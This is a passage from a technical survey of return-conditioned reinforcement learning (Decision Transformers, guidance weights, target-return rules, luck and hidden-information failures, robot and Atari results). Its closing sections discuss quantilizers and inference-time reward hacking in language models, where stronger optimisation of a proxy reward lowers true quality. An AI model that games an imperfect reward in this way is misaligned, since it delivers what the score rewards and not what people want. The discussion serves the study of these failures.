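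| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Humanoid robot in a medium maze | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Robot arm moving one cube, seen by camera | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Robot arm moving two cubes, seen by camera | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Point moving through a maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |

Setting w = 3 scored higher than w = 1 on 17 of the 24 tasks, lower on three and the same on four, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. All the tests were in simulation. In the experiments with advantages, performance rose with w only up to a point.

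These results suggest that return-conditioned models could have a second adjustable setting, the guidance weight w. The exponent on a return prior changes which target the model receives, and the model then responds to that target as it did in training, with w = 1. Guidance would strengthen the model's response to a given target by exaggerating the difference between its actions with and without that target.

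### Robots conditioned on advantage

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used a similar design on real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. A separate network predicts a distribution over 201 levels of return, much like p(R|h). The return is minus the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. The method uses the mean of this distribution to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. The model trains with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input, and normally receives "Advantage: positive" when it runs.

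The exponent β in the formula is 1 by default. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of the model's action distribution and make the robot aggressive. Guidance also does not affect the part of the model that writes subtasks as text. They preferred to adjust the threshold above which an advantage counts as positive instead. A stricter threshold makes the positive label rarer and the steering stronger, but it has to be set before training, while a guidance weight can change at run time.

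After learning from its own attempts, with some human corrections, the robot successfully completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry. The extra practice data account for some of this gain. Amin and colleagues' method also did significantly better than a more conventional reinforcement learning method on the same robot data.

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses guidance to take a robot beyond its original behaviour. The robot makes a batch of attempts and a person selects the best. The model trains on the selected attempts with a label and on all successful attempts without one, then uses guidance to generate the next batch. In the theory, whole attempts are reweighted by a power w of the preference, but the program applies guidance inside the generator of individual actions, so it still guides steps rather than reweighting sequences.

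The height a real robot lifted an object rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres over three rounds with 150 labelled attempts. Reweighting alone could not have taken a fixed model beyond its existing behaviour, so Rho and colleagues retrain the model on batches that each contain slightly more extreme attempts. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds on the real robot, but more aggressive steering reduced it by 20% to 30% in simulation.

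Guidance towards a written instruction, with no reward involved, also has a useful range of strengths. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses it to stop robots from ignoring their instructions and doing whatever the scene suggests. The best weight was 1.5 for two models and 3.0 for a third that relied more on vision, and higher weights made the movements less accurate. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), stronger guidance helped one model with unseen combinations of tasks and scenes, but high strengths made it worse at combinations it had seen.

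Two other projects let the weight change during generation. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small policy that chooses the weight at each step of a diffusion language model. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) applies guidance to a robot's written reasoning, which may be wrong. It tries different weights at single steps, measures the results, and trains a controller to predict which weight will work best. At a weight of 0 the model ignores the reasoning, at 1 it behaves as it would without guidance, and at higher weights the reasoning has more influence.

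## What "no external oracle" means, and other ways to choose the target

Guidance for language models and robots relies on an outside signal, such as labelled reviews or a person's choice of the best attempt. By contrast, Chen and colleagues write that the model can compute the whole formula for their return prior, so the method avoids "any external or oracle information like the optimal path length". An *oracle* here is an outside source that knows the best achievable result.

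### What the claim covers

"No external oracle" means only that, with a return prior, nobody has to enter a target return at run time. In the standard loop, someone does, and a good target is close to the best return achievable from the starting position. With the prior, the model's forecast gives little or no probability to returns that are out of reach, and the prior gives more weight to the highest of the rest.

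Suppose the shortest path takes two steps from node X and six steps from node Y. At X, the model gives paths of two, six and nine steps the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At Y, it gives paths of six, eight and ten steps the same probabilities. A path of k steps gets the weight (11 − k)^10 at both nodes, but the agent aims for two steps 99% of the time at X and for six steps 98% of the time at Y.

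Some hand-set targets, such as the highest return in the dataset, don't need an oracle either. The forecast has the advantage of changing with the situation.

But the forecast describes only what the data policy achieved from similar positions, which may be worse than the best achievable return. If every recorded walk from X took at least four steps, the agent would aim for four, even if a two-step path existed.

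### What people still supply

| Input | Shortest path | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the data | −1 per step, 0 at the goal | Points, reduced to −1, 0 or 1 |
| Direction of preference | Short paths | High returns |
| Scale | Longest walk, T = 10 | Returns from −20 to 100 |
| Strength | Tenth power | κ = 10 |

The rewards define success. In the graph problem, they are the only indication of which node is the goal. But training does not bias the model toward high returns, since it learns to predict good and bad outcomes alike. Making κ negative would steer the same network toward low returns.

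People also choose the scale. Lee and colleagues chose the range from −20 to 100 because it covered most of the returns in their recordings. For robots, Wu and colleagues divided returns into 60 intervals between the minimum and maximum scores from D4RL, the benchmark that supplied their data. A benchmark's maximum score is much closer to oracle information than T, which is a fact about the recorded walks and doesn't reveal the shortest path. Gontier and colleagues also needed each game's maximum score to prepare the training data for their text-game study.

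Someone also has to choose the exponent, usually by running the agent and comparing scores. Lee and colleagues also chose their cutoff for unlikely actions this way.

Chen and colleagues call cloning the best X% of the data unrealistic, because the only way to find the best X is to run the agent in its environment. The same objection applies to choosing the exponent this way.

The "no external oracle" claim therefore holds at run time. Once the settings are fixed, one program can start from any node, or play any of 41 games, without being told the best achievable return. The claim doesn't hold for the whole project, because people defined the rewards and chose the scale and the strength, sometimes with help from test runs.

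### One factor for every game

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) set a stricter standard and count the formula as human knowledge. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, they argue that Lee and colleagues replaced a manually set target with a human assumption about expert play, and that a single assumption cannot suit games with very different scoring.

The shared upper limit of 100 is a problem because some games never reach it in the data. The exponential shape can also be wrong. Tatematsu and Wachi measured how the share of expert episodes varied with the return in Amidar and found something closer to a bell curve than an exponential.

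They also criticise the forecast. In Amidar, the recorded returns were concentrated at high values, while the forecast had a clearly different shape. Multiplying a wrong forecast by a correct factor would still give the wrong targets.

The two errors can add up, as with the targets of 60 to 100 described earlier, which matched no episode in the recordings Tatematsu and Wachi checked.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to avoid such targets. It studies models that receive targets for both cost and return. Its guarantee that a model will meet a target assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model, and still depends on how well the data represent that target.

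### Counting expert episodes

Tatematsu and Wachi's first repair replaces the exponential with a count from the data:

P(expert|R) ∝ n_expert(R) / N(R)

N(R) is the number of recorded episodes with return R, and n_expert(R) is the number of those labelled expert. The recordings follow an agent as it learns, so Tatematsu and Wachi labelled the final 10% of its episodes in each game as expert. They computed the shares once, before play starts.

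Suppose a game has 1,000 recorded episodes, of which 100 are expert. The network's forecast at the start is nearly right, but it wrongly assigns a probability of 0.001 to a return of 100.

| Return | Episodes | Expert episodes | Expert share | Forecast | Targets with κ = 10 | Targets with counted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.599 | 9% | 6% |
| 30 | 300 | 54 | 18% | 0.300 | 23% | 54% |
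| 50 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.100 | 41% | 40% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.001 | 27% | 0% |

With κ = 10, the agent targets the impossible return more than a quarter of the time. Using counted shares prevents this, if the program treats the missing share as zero. The last column also matches the returns of the 100 expert episodes, of which 6 earned 10, 54 earned 30 and 40 earned 50. When the forecast is accurate, this repair makes the agent target returns in the same proportions as the experts earned them, whereas a strong tilt would make it target the best return every time.

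The label measures how late in training an episode came, which is only a rough guide to skill. If the share of expert episodes falls at the highest returns, as a bell curve would suggest for Amidar, some of the best episodes must have come earlier in training.

The counts also describe whole episodes, while the target at a later step is the remaining return. Near the end of a game, the agent may be able to earn only two more points, even if no expert episode had a total below 10. The expert share for a return of 2 would then be zero, so the program would rule out the only realistic target unless it smooths the counts.

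### Blending the forecast with the recordings

The other repair corrects the forecast. It combines the network's probabilities with p_data(R), the share of recorded episodes with return R:

log q(R|h) = log P(expert|R) + (1/α) · log p(R|h) + (1 − 1/α) · log p_data(R) + constant

The number α measures how far the forecast is from the recordings:

α = 1 + KL(average forecast over the first 20 steps ‖ p_data)

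If the two agree, α is 1 and the recordings have no influence. If the divergence is 1, α is 2 and the forecast and the recordings have equal weight. The program uses the network's forecast alone for the first 20 steps, then calculates α and keeps it for the rest of the episode.

The correction can be small even when the forecast is poor. Suppose returns of 10, 30 and 50 make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the recordings, but the network predicts them with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Then α is 1.23, and blending raises the probability of a return of 50 from 1% to 1.6%.

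At the other extreme, the printed formula gives an infinite divergence if the network puts any probability on a return that never occurs in the recordings, as an ordinary output layer always does. The forecast would then have no influence, so the targets would no longer depend on what is happening in the game. The program presumably handles zero counts in a way the formula leaves out.

### Results on 39 games

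Tatematsu and Wachi tested both repairs on the released Atari model without retraining it. They played 50 rounds of each of the 39 games, out of the model's 41, that have a published human score. A score of 1 equals the human player's. The table gives the interquartile mean they report and the one we calculated from their average scores for the 39 games. The last two columns give the number of games whose score changed by more than 10%.

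| Version | Reported mean | Mean from the game averages | Games better | Games worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Counted expert shares only | 1.61 | 0.98 | 12 | 9 |
| Blended forecast only | 1.37 | 0.77 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.10 | 14 | 4 |

Together, the repairs improve the reported score by 28%, and most of the gain comes from counting expert episodes. Blending adds little by itself but helps when combined with the counted expert shares. Tatematsu and Wachi also tried these shares with a forecast that was weakened by the factor 1/α but not blended with recorded returns. This version scored 1.59, so the recorded returns themselves seem to matter.

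The game averages show a smaller improvement, of about 11%, and no gain from counted shares alone. The reported means may have been calculated from individual plays rather than from averages, in which case the two columns need not agree. The combination ranks first in both columns, but the contribution of each repair is less certain than it appears from the reported figures.

The combination might work better because the two methods help in different games. In Krull, blending raised the average score from 1.0 to 6.4, and counted shares made almost no difference. In Atlantis, counted shares raised the average from 3.9 to 15.5, while blending alone lowered it to −0.3. The combined version kept most of both gains, although Atlantis scores varied greatly between plays. In Frostbite, the combined version scored 0.19, well below the original 0.50. All these results come from a single trained network.

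Tatematsu and Wachi describe their method as free of human knowledge, but someone has to decide which episodes are expert, which the original rule did not require. They acknowledge that some tasks may have no expert data and that the definition is open to discussion. The final 10% is a convenient choice for recordings of an agent that improves with practice, but logs from a hospital or a shop may have no such order. The program also needs the game's identity to look up the right counts, whereas the original formula is the same for every game.

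### Rules without an exponent

Other methods also predict returns but choose the target without multiplying by a factor. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the predicted returns are 10, 40 and 70, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Rule | Setting | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | κ = 10 | 70 in 78% of samples |
| Highest of N samples | N = 128 | 70 almost every time |
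| Quantile | 0.7 | 40 |
| Learned maximum | Expectile level 0.99 | About 66 |

### The highest of N samples

Lee and colleagues also tried drawing N returns from the forecast and using the highest as the target. If F(R) is the probability that one sample is no higher than R, then

P(highest of N samples ≤ R) = F(R)^N

N replaces κ and is also an exponent, but on a cumulative probability. With N = 1, the agent samples from the forecast and imitates the data policy. In the example, the chance of drawing a return of 70 at least once is about 41% with five samples and 77% with 14, the latter being close to the result for κ = 10.

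Only the order of the returns matters. If the three returns were 10, 11 and 12, the highest of 14 samples would still be the best return 77% of the time, while κ = 10 would select it only 11% of the time. This makes the rule attractive for a game like Freeway, where the returns cover a short range. But it favors a rare return just as strongly when it is one point better as when it is 60 points better.

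The rule doesn't use R_low or R_high, although the Atari network still needs a fixed range to turn returns into tokens. Lee and colleagues found that the rule worked about as well as the tilt, but they give no scores. They also applied a stricter cutoff to unlikely actions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new targets.

### A chosen quantile

The LinkedIn notification system in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantile in place of the exponent. For each notification, the model chooses whether to show a badge on the app, send a push message or send nothing. It has separate rewards for clicks and visits, and a penalty for sending too many messages.

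The standard loop was a poor fit for this task. A user may click on a notification after the system has already made its next decision, so the program can't subtract that reward from the target in time. The sequence of notifications also has no final step, so the return covers a fixed period ahead, with later rewards counting for less. Ocejo and colleagues also wanted to keep the target close to the returns that actually occur.

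Their network learns quantiles through a loss that weights errors differently by direction. For a quantile level a, each unit by which the actual return exceeds the prediction adds a to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − a. At a = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that only 10% of returns exceed.

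The network learns the quantiles at a few levels, and the program interpolates between them. If the 0.5 quantile is 8 and the 0.75 quantile is 12, the 0.7 quantile is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 12, or 11.2. An operator can therefore change the level without retraining and set a different one for each reward.

Ocejo and colleagues used quantile levels around 0.7, a mild setting roughly equivalent to taking the higher of two samples, which falls at or below the 0.7 quantile about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The operator doesn't need to know the range of returns or the best possible result. But the team tuned the levels in live tests, each on 2% of users for a week, so the system still relied on outside feedback.

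The tests indicate that the setting works as a control. Raising the quantile for the click reward consistently raised the actual click rate. Compared with LinkedIn's earlier system, which used conservative Q-learning, the best version increased user sessions by 0.72% and sent 1.68% fewer notifications.

Learned quantiles account for only part of this. A basic version, with a constant target for each group of users, had already raised sessions by 0.51%, helped by more detailed information about each user. Switching to learned quantiles did not significantly change sessions, but it cut notifications by a further 1.18% and raised the click rate by 0.43%.

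### A learned maximum

*Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trains its network to predict the highest return in the data from the current situation. For a prediction g and an actual return R, the loss is

|m − 1(R < g)| · (R − g)²

where 1(R < g) is 1 if the return is below the prediction and 0 otherwise. The value of g that minimises the average loss is called an *expectile*, and the level m takes the place of the exponent. At m = 0.5, the best prediction is the mean. At m = 0.99, an error counts 99 times as much when the prediction is too low.

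In the example, the prediction is 25 at m = 0.5, 45 at 0.9, 66 at 0.99 and just under 70 at 0.999. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction approaches the highest recorded return as m approaches 1 and never exceeds it. They conclude that the target stays within the data, but the proof only rules out targets above the highest recorded return. No episode in the example earned 45 or 66, so the model would still receive a target it never saw in training.

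Like the fresh forecast at each node of the graph, a learned maximum can rise during an episode. Zhuang and colleagues describe a maze with two recorded routes that cross. One begins at the start but misses the goal, for a return of 0, while the other begins elsewhere and reaches it, for a return of 1. No fixed target suits both parts of the trip, but the learned maximum is 0 at the start and 1 at the crossing, where the agent can switch to the second route.

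To test this, they compared learned targets with a target set to the highest return in the dataset, using a network trained in the same way. The task was to steer a four-legged robot through a maze. Learned targets improved performance by 19% on two datasets that contained complete routes, and by 70% on two that required the agent to combine routes. Even so, the robot scored only 13.2 and 10.6 out of 100 on the second pair, while a method based on dynamic programming scored 78.5 and 83.5.

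The method needs no range of returns or maximum score, but the user still has to choose m. Zhuang and colleagues tried four values and settled on 0.9 for eight datasets, 0.99 for nine and 0.999 for two. They suggest that setting m too high fits the network to a few extreme returns. In one robot task, m = 0.999 made the network overestimate the returns, though the robot performed no worse.

They also multiplied the maze rewards, originally 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, by 100 to strengthen the signal. Training on one dataset still failed with invalid numbers, so they added 1 to the reward at every step. This solved the problem but also gave longer episodes a higher return.

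*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes learned targets as more practical than hand-set ones. It also covers the Autotuned Decision Transformer, which takes its targets from values learned by a form of Q-learning. This replaces the exponent with a second learning method, which has its own settings. Yang and Zhang use learned action values to correct the model's response to its target. They prove that their method can produce a near-optimal policy when the target is high enough, which would make the exact target less important.

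In the Elastic Decision Transformer, Wu and colleagues use a learned estimate of the maximum return only to choose how much history the network receives. They keep the length with the highest estimate. The target still comes from a tilted forecast, with κ = 10. A short history can help the agent leave a poor route, because the network no longer receives the start of the episode.

Zhuang and colleagues object that this method still needs an initial return from the user, and when they reran the code, they found it very sensitive to that number. Wu and colleagues' appendix suggests why. To save computation, their program hides every earlier return except the first from the network, so the estimates still depend on that value. With the initial return set to the highest in each dataset, the Elastic Decision Transformer scored 0 in both mazes that required combining routes. Zhuang and colleagues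 say they don't know whether a different starting value would have worked better.

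## When asking for a higher return gives worse behaviour

The rules for choosing a target return all rely on an agent earning more when it aims for a higher return. This can fail if high returns in the data came from luck, if the model conditions on a target it generated itself as if it were evidence about the world, or if the recorded reward does not measure what people want.

### Luck in the data

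Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The safe action always returns 50. The gamble returns 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, an average of 10. The data policy picks each action half the time, so 50% of the recorded episodes return 50, 45% return 0 and 5% return 100. We apply the tilt from the Atari model, with its range of 120 points, and assume the model's predictions are exact.

| κ | Average target | Probability of the safe action | Expected return |
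|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 50% | 30.0 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 57% | 32.9 |
| 3 | 52.8 | 62% | 34.9 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 52% | 30.9 |
| 10 | 93.1 | 13% | 15.4 |

The average target keeps rising with κ, but the expected return peaks at 35 when κ is about 2.6 and then falls. Above κ = 5.3, the agent does worse than the data policy. At κ = 10, the value Lee and colleagues used, its expected return is about half the data policy's. No value of κ brings it near the 50 points an agent gets by always playing safe.

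Every recorded episode that returned 50 came from the safe action, so an agent conditioned on a return of 50 takes that action and earns 50. Every episode that returned 0 or 100 came from the gamble, so an agent conditioned on either return gambles and earns 10 on average. A mild tilt raises the average return because it mostly shifts targets from 0 to 50. A strong tilt lowers it by shifting targets from 50 to 100.

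The formula for the induced policy gives the same answer, because it weights each action by its average exp(βR). At κ = 10, this average is 64.5 for the safe action and 417 for the gamble, because exp(βR) is 4,160 for the rare return of 100. The gamble returns only 10 points on average, but the tilt gives it the same weight as a certain return of 72.

When each action's return R is certain, the factor is exp(βR), with no averaging, so it ranks the actions in the same order as their returns. If the gamble always returned 10, the agent at κ = 10 would play safe 97% of the time and earn 48.6 on average.

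### When return conditioning is close to optimal

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which a model with unlimited data gets close to the return it is asked for. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and require the following:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned the target return.
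- **Near-certainty.** After any action, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received.

The average shortfall then has an upper limit:

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Some choice of target also brings the agent within a slightly larger limit of the best possible policy, with 3 replacing 2. If every outcome is certain and the data contain the best achievable return, an agent with that return as its target is optimal.

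For ten-step episodes with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the limit is 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% of episodes earned the target, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing. High returns are usually rarer, so the guarantee tends to weaken as we ask for a higher return. The guarantee also applies only to the standard loop. The Atari program samples a new target at every step, which breaks the consistency condition.

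Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with small examples why chance matters so much. With ε = 0.01, two of them are:

- One action always pays 0.99, while the other pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Both are equally common in the data. An agent that asks for 1 always gambles and averages 0.01, but an agent that asks for 0.99 does well.
- A good action pays 1 in 99% of cases, but the data policy takes it only 1% of the time. A bad action pays 1 in 1% of cases, and the data policy takes it the other 99% of the time. The two actions are equally common among the successful episodes (0.01 × 0.99 each), so an agent that asks for 1 picks each half the time.

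In the second example, no other target helps, because the only other return is 0 and asking for it almost always leads to the bad action. An exponent can only mix these two responses, so it cannot raise the probability of the good action above one half.

Even when every outcome is certain, good episodes may be too rare. In another of their examples, the first move takes the agent to one of two places. In the better place, one action pays 1, and the data policy takes it 10% of the time. In the worse place, one action pays 0.5, and the data policy takes it half the time. To earn 3 points, the data policy must take the paying action three times in the better place (probability 0.001) or six times in the worse place (probability 0.016). An agent that asks for 3 points therefore goes to the worse place 94% of the time.

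A target return favours the better place only if it is above H/2, because the worse place can't produce a return that high. In a 20-step episode, fewer than one recording in ten billion has such a return. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it needs recordings of each move, not of a whole good episode.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this weakness in a simulation where a point moves across a plane. The reward was 1 in a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. The data came from random walks. Those that reached the goal region usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal region, so few walks had a positive return. The return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, though one dynamic programming method still did better.

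### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Sometimes even the best achievable return is a bad target. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a choice between an action that always returns 1 and a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the training data comes from a random policy that takes both equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 were lucky gambles. A model given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

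They prove that an ideal model can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal is independent of the environment's chance events. More exactly, once we know the agent's actions, learning that an episode reached the goal must not change our prediction of how the environment responded. A return of 100 in our first example fails this test, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average:

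1. A network sorts the episodes into groups that reflect how the agent behaved. A second network predicts the next state, and training penalises the first network if the groups make this prediction easier. This discourages it from sorting by luck.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on these averages.

In our example, the safe episodes would get a label of 50 and all the gambles would get 10, whether they won or lost. A tilt of κ = 10 on these labels would select the safe action 97% of the time.

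Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning on their gambling problem, Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average return is 1 in each task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
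| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower limit of 0.2 for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four and does not explain the difference. In a separate test, using 20 times as much data did not improve the return-conditioned model.

ESPER makes training harder. It needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and it trains two networks against each other, a process that is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Different training runs can also group the same episodes differently, which affects the final score.

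Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not account for chance in the rewards. ESPER can also give two very different behaviours the same label if their average returns match, and the agent may then mix them. Their method conditions on z, a learned summary of the future, instead of a return. Training penalises any information in z about the next reward or state that the history and current action do not already provide, so z can describe what the agent will do but not the outcomes of chance events.

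At run time, the program samples many values of z, estimates the average return of each, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. If the training conditions hold exactly, the estimate equals the average return the agent will achieve.

Yang and colleagues tested the problem with the rarely chosen good action. A return-conditioned model and a clone of the successful episodes both chose the two actions equally often, while the new method almost always chose the better one. In a game on slippery ice, the Decision Transformer did about as well as the new method when the policy that collected the data took random actions 30% of the time. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was little better than cloning, but the new method still learned reasonable behaviour.

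The method also makes the system more complicated, because it needs extra networks to summarise the future, propose values of z, estimate their returns and measure unwanted information. The user no longer enters a return directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve stitching.

Conditioning on an action's advantage, as the π∗0.6 robot system does, also averages over luck, but it requires a separate value estimate. These remedies matter most in tasks with a lot of chance. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests, including Atari games and simulated robots, involve little or no chance. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence of how a strong tilt would behave in a market or a hospital.

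### Targets that act as false evidence

During training, every return in the context reflects how the episode actually ended. At run time, the program generates a return and puts it in the same place, and the network cannot distinguish this guess from a real outcome.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the resulting error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but it isn't told where the prize is. When the model acts, it picks a box at random, so its probability of finding the prize is one half. But it then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in the recordings contained one.

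Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, in which the model uses its own action as evidence about the world. The expert's choice revealed where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model chose at random, so its choice carries no information about the prize's location. They add that choosing a desired return is also an action, so conditioning on it can create the same false evidence.

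The effect on a tilted forecast can be large. Suppose a driver was recorded equally often on clear and icy roads, and the driver could see the ice but the model cannot.

| Speed | Clear road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 (crash) |
| Slow | 60 | 60 |

The driver always went fast on clear roads and slowly on icy ones, so no recorded trip crashed. Before each trip, the model predicts returns of 100 and 60 with equal probability. With κ = 10, it samples a target of 100 in 97% of cases. Every recorded trip with that return was fast, so the agent drives fast. Half the roads are icy, so driving fast earns 50 on average, while driving slowly always earns 60.

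A clone of the driver would go fast half the time and earn 55. The tilt lowers the return to 50.3 because the target of 100 acts as evidence that the road is clear.

Averaging over luck does not solve this problem. The average return of the recorded fast trips is 100, so ESPER would label them 100. Yang and colleagues' guarantee also fails, because it assumes the environment responds to each action as it did in the data.

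The problem disappears if the model's observations reveal what the expert knew, for example if a camera shows the ice. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often reveal this knowledge. The risk is probably greater when people based the recorded decisions on information that nobody logged, such as a doctor's impression of a patient.

The paper's general solution is to treat the agent's actions as *interventions*. The model updates its probabilities from what it observes after an action, but not from the fact that it chose the action. In the driving example, the probability of ice would stay at one half whatever target the program picked. This calculation requires knowing what causes what in the data. The paper also shows how to train a network to make this distinction, but the training needs counterfactual signals, which ordinary recordings do not contain.

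Removing old targets from the context would stop them from affecting later forecasts, although the current target would still affect the action. It would also remove information about past rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that these rewards can be worked out from a series of returns, and that a sudden change in reward can signal an important event that the state leaves out. Supplying the observed rewards separately, as the Atari model does, would keep this information.

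### Whether models achieve their targets

Luck and hidden information can explain why a model with perfect predictions misses its target, but real networks also miss targets in simulations with little of either.

Yang and Zhang measured this in 2026 with simulated robots. They requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, ran each target 30 times, and calculated the root-mean-square gap between the requested and achieved scores. An expert again scores 100. Q-Align DT is their own model.

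| Training data | Decision Transformer | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 29.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert skill | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| Walker, medium skill | 30.7 | 6.3 |
| Average over nine datasets | 21.4 | 9.0 |

The Decision Transformer's error of 29.2 is hardly better than that of a model that did not use its target. It usually scores 42.6 on the first dataset, and if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that scored 42.6 every time would have an error of about 30.

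A large error does not always mean poor performance. Two methods that push the agent towards high-value actions had average errors of 33 and 34, but scored much better than the Decision Transformer when the goal was the highest return. Their errors were large because they earned high returns even when the researchers asked for low ones. This is harmless if the user only wants the maximum, but it defeats the purpose of a target meant to make the agent more cautious.

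Missing data are another cause. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), Pei, Zhang and colleagues removed the best episodes from two robot datasets and then asked for various returns. The Decision Transformer often missed targets in the ranges with few examples.

Their remedy samples several target returns close to the requested one and generates an action for each. A value network, which they call a verifier, estimates each action's return, and the program takes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested return. On three medium-skill robot datasets, the average error was 16.2, 10.4 and 12.0 points with the verifier, compared with 26.2, 12.9 and 28.6 without it. The verifier added little computing time because it evaluates all the candidates together.

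For a single decision, Pei and colleagues prove that the error is at most the gap between the request and the closest candidate, plus twice the verifier's largest error. This bound does not guarantee the return of a whole episode. In an illustrative maze, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2, so the agent closely matched the request for 80 but far exceeded the request for 10.

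The verifier could also bring back the problem of luck, because it learns expectiles. At a level of 0.9, the expectile of our first gamble is 50, the same as the safe action's return, so the verifier could fail to distinguish the two.

### A recorded reward that misses the point

An agent can achieve exactly the return we ask for and still behave badly, because the recorded reward may leave out something people care about. The Atari model is a mild example. Its returns count scoring events rather than points, so an agent can earn a higher return but a lower game score.

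The mismatch can be more serious outside games. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduces Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers*, agents that optimise only to a limited degree. *When to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer as an agent that ranks possible actions by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as ordinary human behaviour.

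A quantilizer uses expected scores, so lucky outcomes do not distort its choices if its estimates are accurate. In our first example, with q = 0.5, it would always take the safe action. Its main attraction is that it limits harm, because restricting the choice to the best 10% of behaviour makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before.

The other rules have similar limits. Taking the highest of N samples makes a rare return at most N times as likely, because the return must appear among the samples to be chosen. The exponential tilt multiplies each return's probability by a factor, and across the allowed range the largest factor is at most exp(κ) times the smallest, so no return or action can become more than exp(κ) times as likely.

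Suppose the data policy takes a harmful action once in a million decisions, and this action earns the highest recorded reward.

| Rule | Largest possible increase | Harmful action, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, κ = 2 | 7.4 times | 1 in 135,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highest of 128 samples | 128 times | 1 in 7,800 |
| Tilt, κ = 10 | 22,000 times | 1 in 45 |

These are worst cases. The tilt comes close to its limit only when nearly all other outcomes have the lowest possible return. If the harmful action returns 100 and everything else returns 40, κ = 10 makes the harmful action about 148 times as likely, close to the limit for 128 samples.

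The limits can multiply over several decisions. A 10% quantilizer that makes ten separate choices could make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. The exponential tilt avoids this when every outcome is certain and the forecasts are exact, because it then reweights whole episodes. The limit for the entire episode remains exp(κ), provided all total returns lie within the range.

### Over-optimisation at run time

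Language models provide the clearest evidence of what happens when a program optimises an imperfect score at run time. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Researchers call this score the *proxy reward* and the quality people actually want the *true reward*.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model has probably overrated the answer with the highest proxy reward among many.

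They prove that, as best-of-N sampling or an exponential tilt gets stronger, the average true reward can change direction at most once, from rising to falling or the reverse. In our gamble, the proxy is the sampled target and the true reward is the return the agent actually achieves. The average achieved return rises until κ = 2.6 and then falls.

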